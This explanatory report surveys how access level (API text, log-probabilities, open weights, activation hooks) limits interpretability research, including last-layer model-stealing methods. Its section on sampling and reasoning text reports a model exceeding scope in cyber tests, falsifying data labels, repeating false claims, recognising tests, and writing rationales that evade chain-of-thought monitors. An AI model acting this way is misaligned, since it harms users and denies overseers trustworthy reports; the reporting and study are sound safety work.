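# Access levels for AI interpretability research: inference APIs, open weights and activation hooks

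## What each level of access lets a researcher see and change

Interpretability research on language models studies how a model computes its output from its input. A large language model is a neural network that extends a text one small piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers set during training and fixed while the model runs. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, stop it partway, and read or overwrite any number it has computed so far. Most users of the best-known models have no copy. They send text to an inference API, a network interface to a model running on the provider's hardware, and get text back.

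Researchers have different levels of access to a model, and their level limits which explanations of it they can test. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but outsiders can reach a closed-weight model only through an API or something similar. Developers also save many versions of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during and after training, and a finding about one checkpoint may not hold for the next.

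### From prompt to sampled token

Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", a capable model adds "Seattle". *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes the arithmetic of the decoder-only transformer, the design behind most current language models.

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's row in an embedding matrix, which is a vector typically several thousand numbers long. Older transformers add a second vector for the token's position, while most recent ones encode position later, inside attention. An API user knows the text they sent but may not know the whole input, because the provider can put a system prompt (a block of standing instructions) before their text.

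The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. A layer makes two additions, one from attention and one from a small feed-forward network that many authors call the MLP:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{Attn}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

(Zhang and colleagues leave out the normalisation steps inside each layer to keep the equations short.) Attention moves information between positions. It consists of many heads, and each head computes a matrix of weights

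$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{(xW_Q)(xW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} + M\right)$$

where $M$ blocks every position from drawing on later ones. Each row of $A$ sums to one. The head then adds $A(xW_V)W_O$ to the stream, a weighted mixture of vectors that it has computed from the current and earlier tokens. In the example, a head at the final "of" could bring over information from the position of "Needle". The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies by another matrix, and the numbers in the middle are the activations of its neurons.

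Every component adds to the same stream, so the final vector is the sum of the embedding and all the later contributions. A researcher with access to these parts can calculate how much each one added to the score of "Seattle". An ordinary API returns none of them. It also doesn't return the residual vectors, of which a ten-token prompt in an 80-layer model produces 800, one per token per layer. The provider may not keep them either. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) notes that activations exist only briefly and that operators rarely store them.

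After the last layer the model normalises the residual vector at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the whole step in one line, with $h_L$ for the final residual vector and LN for the normalisation:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\leq t}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L))$$

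Logits are the model's raw scores, one for each possible next token. The softmax turns them into probabilities, whose logarithms are $\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Because the subtracted term is the same for every token, log-probabilities preserve the order of the tokens and the differences between their logits, and lose only a common offset.

Some APIs return these values only for the few highest-ranked tokens, which is enough for certain methods. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a technique that compares a model's next-token distributions before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) to work out what the fine-tuning changed. The simplest version uses only the ranks of tokens, so it works equally well with logits or log-probabilities. It can still fail if the API returns only the top five tokens, because the lists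 from before and after fine-tuning may share few or no tokens.

Finally, a decoding rule picks one token. It may take the most probable, or draw at random after removing unlikely candidates or sharpening the distribution. The model appends the token to the input and starts again. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, a survey of ways to measure a model's uncertainty, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) write the output as $y = f_{\text{decoding}}(P_{\mathcal{V}}(x,\theta))$. This separates the distribution that the weights $\theta$ produce for input $x$ from the rule that selects from it. A text-only API returns only the selected tokens, so a reply of "Seattle" looks the same whether its probability was 0.99 or 0.3. Without log-probabilities, a user has to send the prompt many times to estimate that probability. If an API also shows the model's reasoning, that text is also output, generated token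 by token in the same loop.

### Reading, changing and taking gradients

A researcher with access to the inside of this computation can perform three basic operations. Reading an activation means copying the vector at some layer and token without altering the run. Changing an activation means overwriting that vector so that later layers compute from the new value. Researchers usually do both through a hook, a piece of code attached to one point in the model. Taking a gradient means calculating how fast an output number, such as the logit of "Seattle", would change if each internal number moved slightly. This requires a backward pass through the weights.

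Reading alone gives correlations. A vector may contain information that no later layer uses, and as Zhang and colleagues note, a later layer may cancel a component with a large activation. An intervention tests the link directly. Let $F$ be the output number of interest and $o$ an activation. The researcher replaces $o$ with another value $\tilde{o}$, holds everything else about the run fixed, and measures

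$$\Delta F(o) = F(do(o \leftarrow \tilde{o})) - F(o)$$

Nothing else differed, so any difference in the output must come from the replacement. Zhang and colleagues call such methods the gold standard for finding the parts responsible for a behaviour. The result depends on the choice of $\tilde{o}$. Setting an activation to zero can put the model in a state that no real text would produce, which makes a collapse of the output hard to interpret. A null result is also weaker evidence than a positive one, because another component may carry the same information.

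Testing every head and neuron in a large model separately is slow because each intervention needs its own forward pass. Gradients give an approximation, $F(o + \Delta o) - F(o) \approx \nabla_o F^{\top} \Delta o$, which scores all components from one forward and one backward pass. The error grows with the square of the change, so it can be large when a whole activation is replaced. Researchers therefore often use gradients to shortlist components, then confirm the shortlist with interventions.

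### The standard methods

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run, usually on a slightly different prompt. If the change moves the answer towards the other run's answer, the inserted activation carried information that mattered for the answer. A related procedure, ablation, replaces the activation with zero or an average value to test whether the model depends on the component at all.

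A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the activations of one layer. High accuracy shows that the property can be recovered from that layer, but not that the model uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) stresses this limitation in its review of the field.

Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream while the model generates text, to change its behaviour. The method relies on models representing many features as directions in activation space, a finding for which *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) cites a large body of evidence. The effect depends on the vector's strength and the layer where the researcher adds it, and *CBMAS* (2026) proposes varying both systematically.

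The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to a residual vector from a middle layer. This ranks the possible next tokens as if the model had stopped at that layer. In the example, it could show at which layer "Seattle" first ranks top.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few active features from a very large dictionary. The need for it arises because models seem to store more features than they have neurons, so that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. The SAE computes feature strengths $a = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}})$ and a reconstruction $\hat{x} = aW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$, and training minimises

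$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|a\|_1$$

where the second term penalises having many features active at once. Zhang and colleagues put the usual dictionary at 16 to 128 times the width of the model's own vectors. Researchers normally train a separate SAE for each layer, which is expensive for large models. The reconstruction is never exact, so an explanation in terms of SAE features is an explanation of $\hat{x}$, and its value for the real model depends on how small the remaining error is.

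Some newer techniques train or prompt a language model to describe an activation in ordinary sentences. They also start from a vector read out of the model being studied.

### Black, grey and white boxes

The usual terms for access levels come from security and software testing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) adapted them to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, while arguing that outside auditors need more than query access. Black-box access lets a user design inputs and study the outputs, which is what most third-party evaluators currently get, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as input embeddings, some activations or sampling probabilities. White-box access covers everything, including weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune.

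Casper and colleagues add two categories. De facto white-box access lets a user run any process on the model indirectly but not copy its parameters. This is enough for most interpretability experiments, which need the results of computations on the weights but not the weight file itself. Outside-the-box access is information about how developers built and deployed the system, including training data, source code, documentation and internal test results. It is independent of access to the model's internals, so a person can have a great deal of one and none of the other.

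Their summary table marks mechanistic interpretability and fine-tuning as impossible with grey-box access, but its example of grey-box access is sampling probabilities. The definition of grey-box access also includes activations, which clearly make some interpretability possible.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, including Casper, 2026) keeps the black-box, grey-box and white-box levels but moves some kinds of access between them. Black-box access can include several checkpoints, raw reasoning text and a version of the model without harmlessness training. Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data counts as grey-box access, while fine-tuning with a custom loss function, the formula that training minimises, counts as white-box. The paper lists model access, information about training and deployment, and evaluation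 time separately, then combines them into three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3.

The bundles do not exactly match the black-, grey- and white-box categories. Model access in AL2, the grey-box bundle, includes log-probabilities, fine-tuning, sampling controls and the responses of safety classifiers, but not activations. An evaluator with AL2 could therefore fine-tune the model but could not train a probe on its activations.

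Other authors draw the boundaries elsewhere, and they disagree most about output probabilities. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, class log-probabilities as grey-box, as does *Diff Mining*. Ou and colleagues use only two levels and class token probabilities as white-box. *Adapting in the Dark* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on adapting image classifiers behind an API, describes a "strict black-box setting" in which the user receives the full vector of output probabilities. But *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) uses "strict black-box" for access without per-token logits.

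Dehghantanha and Homayoun use the colours differently. In their account of investigations after an AI system has caused harm, grey-box access means access to the deployment surface: server logs, prompts, retrieved documents and records of the tools an AI agent called. Their typical grey-box investigator is a company that builds a product on someone else's model and may have thousands of pages of logs but no activations.

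One reason to count log-probabilities as grey-box is that they are an intermediate result of the computation, which decoding discards, leaving text. Even so, readers learn little from the term "grey-box access" unless the author lists what the researcher could read and change. The common methods are sorted below by what they require a researcher to read and change.

| Method | What the researcher must be able to do | Minimum access |
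| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Send text and receive text | Black-box |
| Response prefilling | Write the start of the model's reply and let it continue | Black-box, if the API accepts a partial reply |
| Log-probability analysis | Read scores for candidate tokens | Grey-box |
| Probing | Read activations at a chosen layer, for labelled examples | Grey-box, if it includes that layer |
| Logit lens | Read residual vectors and apply the final normalisation and unembedding | Grey-box, if the host supplies or runs those last two steps |
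| SAE features | Read activations at a layer for which an SAE exists | Grey-box for reading features; de facto white-box for changing them |
| Activation patching | Read activations from one run and write them into another | De facto white-box |
| Steering | Add a vector to activations during generation | De facto white-box |
| Gradient attribution | Run a backward pass | De facto white-box |
| Fine-tuning | Update the weights | De facto white-box for Casper and colleagues; grey-box for Charnock and colleagues if limited to custom data |

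The table lists the access each method needs in principle. A provider could offer steering through an API but nothing else from the lower rows, which would fit none of the standard levels. Researchers with the necessary access may still lack the resources to run an experiment. Training a new SAE, for example, requires activations from a very large amount of text, far more than reading an existing SAE's features does.

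Downloading an open-weight model gives a researcher the access in every row of the table, but not the training data. Casper and colleagues list evaluating the data as impossible with white-box access alone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include training data in their definition of white-box, so by their definition a downloaded checkpoint gives only partial white-box access. A researcher with the checkpoint can trace which layers produce "Seattle" but has no record of which documents the fact came from.

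Researchers who want to know whether a text was in the training set must then infer it from the model's behaviour. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* does this using the model's continuations of the text, without logits. On WikiMIA, a standard benchmark for this task, it beat the best earlier text-only method by 4.6 points of AUC. AUC is the probability, given here as a percentage, that a method ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training set. On OPT-6.7B, whose open weights also allow methods that use logits, it beat the strongest of those methods at every text length in the benchmark.

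## Commercial inference APIs: what text and token probabilities reveal

Researchers who study a closed-weight model are limited to what its provider's API offers. The API always returns text. Depending on the model and its settings, it may also return token probabilities or readable reasoning, or let researchers write the start of the reply. Providers have withdrawn some of these features from their newest models.

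### What OpenAI and Anthropic return

According to OpenAI's *Create a model response* (September 2026), the Responses API can return the log-probability of each token in a reply, along with those of the most likely alternatives. Recent OpenAI models can reason in writing before they answer, and a setting called reasoning effort controls how much. In *Using GPT-6*, as of 25 November 2026, OpenAI tells developers to drop log-probabilities from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". The company's strongest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, don't offer the "none" setting, so they return no log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it. But Terra reasons at medium effort by default, so a researcher who turns reasoning off to get its log-probabilities is not measuring the model in its default condition.

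The lists of alternative tokens are short. Users of OpenAI's developer forum reported getting 20 alternatives per token from GPT-4.1 nano (*Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*) and from GPT-5.4 (*GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*). The second thread also reports problems with the same request on GPT-5.4 mini. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-4's, 20 scores cover one token in 5,000.

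OpenAI's rule about reasoning effort also covers temperature and top-p, two settings that control how randomly the decoding rule picks a token. Anthropic has a similar restriction. According to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), requests that set temperature, top-p or top-k can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, launched on 7 October 2026. Without these settings, a researcher can sample a model repeatedly but can't choose the decoding rule.

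Both companies hide the raw reasoning of their hosted models. OpenAI's Responses API can include reasoning in a reply only as encrypted data, which developers can send back in the next request but can't read. Developers can ask for a summary. OpenAI's documentation, as quoted in the forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, lists "concise" and "detailed" versions that vary by model. OpenAI writes in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* that its hosted models won't offer raw reasoning through Chat Completions, its older interface, "for the time being". The open-weight gpt-oss models can return raw reasoning.

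Anthropic also returns reasoning in encrypted form, as "thinking blocks". Haiku 5.5 omits the readable text unless the developer requests a summary. A beta setting called "updates" leaves the reasoning field empty and returns short progress notes instead. Users can't switch off reasoning in Claude Opus 5.5, launched on 22 September 2026, so they can't compare its answers with and without reasoning.

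Newer Claude models no longer support response prefilling, in which a developer writes the start of a reply and the model continues it. Researchers used prefilling to test what a model would say after a beginning it had not chosen, such as the first words of a confession. Anthropic still documented the feature in July 2025, with an example in which the model continues "Hello, my name is" with "Claude". By 2 April 2026 the software vendor Agno was working around its removal, and its *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) states that Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it. A user post from June 2026, *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, quotes the error message from a prefilled request, and Anthropic's notes on Haiku 5.5 also warn of an error. Researchers can still run a weaker version of the experiment by inventing a conversation history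 in OpenAI's Responses API, which accepts earlier assistant messages as input.

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic launched on 9 November 2026, returns an error if a developer edits an earlier message and then sends back a thinking block that came after it. This prevents researchers from changing the question while keeping the model's reasoning fixed, a natural way to test which of the two the answer depends on.

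Fine-tuning through an API lets users influence a model's weights without seeing them. In May 2026 OpenAI listed a guide to direct preference optimisation, a form of fine-tuning on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

### What the scores determine

Token probabilities contain exact information about one part of a model, its last layer. Let $h$ be the normalised residual vector at the final position, with $d$ numbers, and let $W$ be the $v \times d$ unembedding matrix, where $v$ is the size of the vocabulary. The logits are

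$$z = Wh$$

Although $v$ is typically tens or hundreds of thousands, only the few thousand numbers in $h$ determine the logit vector. Now put the logit vectors from $n$ prompts side by side as the columns of a matrix $Z$, and the corresponding $h$ vectors side by side in $H$. Then $Z = WH$. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns of which none is a combination of the others, and the rank of a product can't exceed the rank of either factor. Since $W$ has only $d$ columns,

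$$\text{rank}(Z) \leq d$$

however many prompts $Z$ includes. If $W$ has full rank and the prompts are varied enough for $H$ to have rank $d$ as well, the two sides are equal.

A toy model with five tokens and $d = 2$ shows how this works. Suppose

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

One prompt produces $h = (3, 1)$, so its logits are $(3, 1, 4, 2, 7)$. Another produces $h = (1, 2)$ and logits $(1, 2, 3, -1, 4)$. A third, with $h = (2, -1)$, gives $(2, -1, 1, 3, 3)$, which is the first logit vector minus the second. The logits for every other prompt are also a linear combination of the first two vectors. Someone who saw only the logits would find that their rank never exceeds 2, however many prompts they tried, and conclude that $d = 2$. They could also find that the fifth logit is always twice the first plus the second.

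APIs that return scores give log-probabilities, which differ from the logits by an offset. This offset changes from prompt to prompt and can raise the rank by one. Subtracting the average from each vector removes it. For example, the first logit vector above has an average of 3.4 and becomes $(-0.4, -2.4, 0.6, -1.4, 3.6)$, and subtracting the average from its log-probabilities gives the same vector. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) uses this step and proves that the probabilities have the same low-dimensional structure as the logits.

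Real measurements include rounding errors, so a matrix of them almost always has full rank. Researchers therefore look for $d$ in its singular values, which measure how much the columns extend in each independent direction. The first $d$ are large and the rest are close to zero, so the sharpest drop comes right after the first $d$. Each column also needs scores for the same tokens, and more than $d$ of them, because the rank can't exceed the number of rows. With twenty scores per prompt, for example, the rank is at most 20.

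### How researchers inferred hidden sizes in 2024

Two groups applied this argument to commercial models at about the same time, when APIs were more permissive. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024) first checked it on six open models whose hidden size, the usual name for $d$, was public. The estimates were within 1 of the true value for five of them, including LLaMA 65B, where the estimate of 8,192 was exact.

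The remaining model, GPT-2 Small, has a hidden size of 768, but the method estimated 757. When Carlini and colleagues examined the model's final activations directly, they found only 757 distinct directions at the default numerical precision. The other 11 appeared at higher precision, with very small singular values. The method had measured how many dimensions the model used to a noticeable degree, which can be fewer than the architecture provides.

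With OpenAI's permission, the researchers then tested five of its production models. They inferred hidden sizes of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, and OpenAI confirmed both. They also found the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. For ada and babbage, they recovered the whole unembedding matrix, apart from an unknown change of basis, for under $20.

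Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 outputs from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in February 2024. The singular values of these outputs dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. Hidden sizes are usually powers of two, so they guessed that the true size was 4,096 and suggested that some corrupted outputs had raised the measured value. Their guess may be right, but it rests partly on that convention. They also suggested that the model had about 7 billion active parameters, because most known transformers of that width do. This is a much weaker inference. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, could have many more in total.

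In response to Carlini and colleagues, OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers had reason to keep the method possible, because customers could use it to check what they were getting. The set of logit vectors a model can produce works as a signature. In their test on Pythia-70M, a small open model, an output from one training checkpoint matched that checkpoint's signature but not those of neighbouring checkpoints. If a model's outputs changed but its signature did not, the provider might have edited a hidden prompt or changed only earlier layers. If both changed, the provider had probably fine-tuned the whole model. Such checks would help interpretability researchers who need to know whether two experiments a month apart used the same checkpoint, a problem that also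 arises with hosted copies of open models.

The rank argument doesn't extend beyond the last layer, and even there it leaves something open. Let $G$ be any invertible $d \times d$ matrix. Then

$$Wh = (WG)(G^{-1}h)$$

so a model with matrix $WG$ and hidden vectors $G^{-1}h$ produces exactly the same logits. In the toy model, doubling the first column of $W$ and halving the first entry of every $h$ changes nothing that an API user can see: the fifth logit for the first prompt was $2 \times 3 + 1 = 7$ and is now $4 \times 1.5 + 1 = 7$. Carlini and colleagues prove that outputs can't fix $W$ exactly in a transformer with residual connections. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes a refinement that narrows $G$ to rotations and reflections, using the fact that the final normalisation places the hidden vectors on a sphere. A researcher who recovered $W$ in this way still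 couldn't tell what any single coordinate of the residual stream was doing.

*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* also points out that rank can exceed the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of quantities that vary independently. If the hidden vectors in the toy model always had the form $(t, t^2)$, they would lie on a curve that spans both dimensions, so the rank would be 2, but the single number $t$ would determine each vector. Something similar can happen when a non-linear layer with a narrow middle comes just before the output. The intrinsic dimension would then reveal the bottleneck where the rank does not.

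### Same outputs, different insides

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers below the last one, because those layers are non-linear. A more basic obstacle is that two networks can differ internally and still give identical outputs for every input, so no amount of querying could tell them apart.

Some of these differences are trivial. An MLP with non-linear function $\sigma$ computes $\sigma(xW_1)W_2$. Let $P$ be a matrix that reorders the neurons. Since $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately,

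$$\sigma(xW_1P)\,P^{\top}W_2 = \sigma(xW_1)W_2$$

A layer with four neurons has 24 such orderings, and a layer with thousands has an astronomical number. The ordering matters little to an explanation. If "neuron 7 responds to city names" becomes "neuron 2 responds to city names", the mechanism is the same.

Differences in algorithm matter more. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues studied small networks trained on modular addition, which wraps around at a fixed number, as hours do. On a 12-hour clock, $8 + 6 = 2$. Earlier work had found that some networks solve this with what Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm, which represents each number as an angle on a circle, adds the two angles and reads off the result. With 30° per hour, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Their sum is 420°, the same direction as 60°, which is 2.

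Other networks use what the paper calls the Pizza algorithm. They also place the numbers on a circle, but they average the two points instead of adding the angles. For points at angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the midpoint is

$$\cos\left(\frac{\alpha - \beta}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2},\ \sin\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\right)$$

The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies at 210°, inside the circle. The midpoint of 3 and 11, which also add up to 2, lies at 30°, directly across the centre. All pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on this one line through the centre, and each other sum has its own line, so the network can identify the sum from the line. The method is weak when two numbers are opposite each other, such as 4 and 10, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. Zhong and colleagues found that networks often run several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel,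 which can help because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle may not be on another.

The trained networks switched sharply between the Clock and Pizza algorithms as the experimenters varied the network's width and the strength of its attention. Someone who sees only the answers can't tell which algorithm a network uses, because both give 2 for $8 + 6$.

Log-probabilities could help a little here. In the formula above, the factor $\cos((\alpha-\beta)/2)$ shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the circle, so a network with a single copy of the Pizza algorithm would be less confident about some pairs than others. An ideal Clock network would not show this pattern. This evidence would not be conclusive, because a 12-hour clock has only 144 pairs of numbers, and a network that had stored the logits for all of them could match either algorithm exactly. To find out which algorithm a network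 uses, a researcher has to look at its activations or intervene on them.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) later examined trained networks of both types and found that they follow the same more general plan, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to this theorem, several partial descriptions of a number, such as its remainders after division by 3 and by 4, can together determine the number. In a Pizza network that added numbers modulo 59, each neuron in one group responded to numbers about 4 apart, such as $a - 4$, $a$ and $a + 4$. Such a group only narrows down the answer, so the network combines several groups to determine it. A Clock network showed the same structure. Whether the two networks use different algorithms therefore depends on how detailed the description is. Researchers had to look inside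 the networks to reach either description, because the networks' answers alone would not have supported it.

### What prompting and sampling can establish

Many questions about a model concern its behaviour, and a black-box experiment can answer these as rigorously as an intervention on activations. The researcher changes only one thing in the prompt and compares the outputs over many runs. If the outputs differ by more than chance would explain, the change in the prompt caused the difference.

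OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this before the model's release. UK AISI gave the model difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. In some runs, the model attacked targets outside the exercise, including simulated open-source projects. This happened in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when UK AISI edited them to rule out internet access more explicitly. The gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance, so the wording of the instructions made a large difference.

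The experiment doesn't show how the wording had its effect. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and UK AISI could not yet tell how far this influenced Astra's actions. The counts could be the same whether a model holds back because it respects the scope or because it suspects a test.

Repeated sampling also measures behaviour too rare to show up in a handful of prompts. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a researcher who ran the task only 100 times would have an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. The older GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs. Apollo then added an explanation of the harm that inaccurate data would cause, and found no false labels in 20,000 runs. At Astra's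 earlier rate, about 34 of those runs would have contained them.

Log-probabilities can't replace sampling when an agent's behavior, such as falsifying data, depends on thousands of tokens. They give the probability of only the next token, and there are far too many possible continuations to add up their probabilities. For a single token, log-probabilities are more precise than sampling. If "Seattle" has a probability of 0.3, an estimate from 100 samples will usually fall between 0.21 and 0.39.

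At its highest reasoning effort, Astra wrote in 50.6% of Apollo's samples that it might be in a test. Because of this, and because Apollo had three days for testing, it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. More samples from the same test would not solve the first problem, because the model could still recognise the test.

Researchers can also ask a model why it did something. This costs almost nothing, and the answer may suggest a new hypothesis. But the explanation is a new output, computed afterward, and may not describe the computation that produced the earlier one. When Apollo asked Astra follow-up questions about data Astra had falsified, the model sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction. A self-explanation is therefore most useful when it makes a prediction that researchers can test. If a model says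 it rejected a loan application because of the applicant's income, a researcher can change the income and see whether the decision changes. Researchers have also deliberately trained models to give false explanations, to test whether internal evidence can expose them.

### Reasoning text as evidence

The reasoning a model writes before its answer is more plausible evidence of how it reached that answer than an explanation it gives afterwards. Each token of reasoning becomes part of the input for the next one, so the text can affect the answer. When a task is too long to complete in a single pass through the layers, the model has to rely on that text. But the model can also do a good deal of computation within its layers without writing it down, and the reasons it writes may not be the ones that affected the answer. Researchers call reasoning text faithful when it reflects what produced the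 answer.

OpenAI tested this for Astra with evaluations that Guan and colleagues published in 2025, and described the results in the system card. Astra performed a task, then a monitor model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read a record of the run and answered a question about it. The monitor saw only Astra's reasoning in some conditions, only Astra's actions and final outputs in others, and everything in others. OpenAI then compared the monitor's answers with the known facts.

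The evaluations use three types of task. In an intervention task, the experimenters change something, for example by adding a hint to the prompt, and the monitor must judge whether the change influenced the answer. In a process task, such as a mathematical problem that only certain theorems can solve, the monitor must identify the steps Astra took. In an outcome-property task, the monitor must predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

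Intervention tasks come closest to a direct test of faithfulness, because comparing runs with and without the hint shows whether the hint had an effect. The comparison can show this for a group of runs but not for a single run. If a model gives answer B in 40% of runs without the hint and 60% with it, the hint accounts for about a third of the B answers in the runs that included it, but the counts don't show which ones. OpenAI filters the data to reduce this noise and leaves out intervention results when fewer than 10% of cases show a detectable effect.

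The score, called g-mean², combines two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

TPR is the share of positive cases that the monitor catches, and TNR is the share of negative cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). A monitor that flags every run scores zero because it clears no negative cases.

When the monitor saw only the reasoning, it scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter reasoning, which was more often empty or nearly so and often lacked the evidence the monitor needed. In several environments, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer reasoning texts of similar length.

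More troublingly, Astra remained harder to monitor in two environments, Health Queries: Patient Opinion and Destructive Actions, even when it wrote at length. The experimenters' intervention shifted its answers, but its reasoning gave what OpenAI describes as an independent-looking rationale, which was plausible and showed no sign of the intervention. Oddly, in the patient-opinion environment, Astra's final answers cited the intervention more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so there the answers were a better guide to the intervention's influence than the reasoning was.

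The scores can mislead. In the ShadeArena environment, both models leaked the same confidential figures, but the monitor that saw only actions caught Astra more often. OpenAI's explanation is that Astra was less skilled at hiding the figures, though no less inclined to hide them. In a set of impossible coding tasks, part of the difference came from wording. Astra tended to describe a workaround that cheated as normal restructuring of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it a way around the rule.

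OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and published its overall judgement the same day. Its *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's "monitorability has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol". OpenAI found Astra less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what the reasoning contains. However, OpenAI notes that the finding that Astra could evade monitors came largely from tests that instructed it to do so, and that it saw no sign of the model hiding messages inside innocent-looking reasoning. OpenAI's other tests indicated that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions.

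The system card also reports that Astra can do much more than earlier models when prevented from reasoning in text. UK AISI's tests suggest that the length of the tasks it can complete in this condition may have grown about tenfold. The argument that reasoning text must be informative because the model needs it applies to fewer tasks as models become able to do more without writing.

OpenAI's monitor read Astra's raw reasoning. API users get at most a summary, which can leave out more than the raw reasoning does, so their evidence is weaker. The most direct test of whether an answer depends on the reasoning is to edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If a researcher inserts an arithmetic error and the model still gives the correct answer, the answer did not depend on that step. API users can't run this test on current OpenAI and Anthropic models, whose reasoning is encrypted,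 but anyone who has downloaded gpt-oss can.

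## Hosted copies of open models: whether the endpoint serves the published weights

The largest open-weight models need more hardware than most researchers have. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) points out that most users of Llama 3.1 405B have to rely on a company that hosts it. The company offers an endpoint, an address to which users send requests for a named model, but they can't see what the endpoint is running under that name.

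A mismatch between the served and published weights is a problem for researchers who study behaviour through an endpoint and internals on a downloaded copy. They might collect thousands of refusals through the endpoint, then search the copy's activations for the cause. If the weights differ, the mechanism they find in the copy may not be the one that produced the refusals.

### What can change behind a model's name

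An endpoint can differ from a downloaded copy in its weights, their numerical precision, the system prompt or the software. The most drastic change is a different set of weights. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from 29 January 2026, when the host Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Together AI recorded the change in its public changelog, but a researcher who didn't read it could have kept comparing the endpoint's answers with activations from the old model, which is half the size of the new one.

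Hosts can also serve the same model with its weights stored less precisely, which is called quantisation. This saves memory and money: a model with 70 billion weights needs 140 GB at 16 bits per weight but 70 GB at 8 bits. Quantisation shifts every weight slightly, and the effect on the output is hard to detect. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, measured an accuracy of 78.17% for Llama 3 70B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 77.84% for an 8-bit version. They also trained classifiers to distinguish text written by four models from text written by their 8-bit versions, and the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

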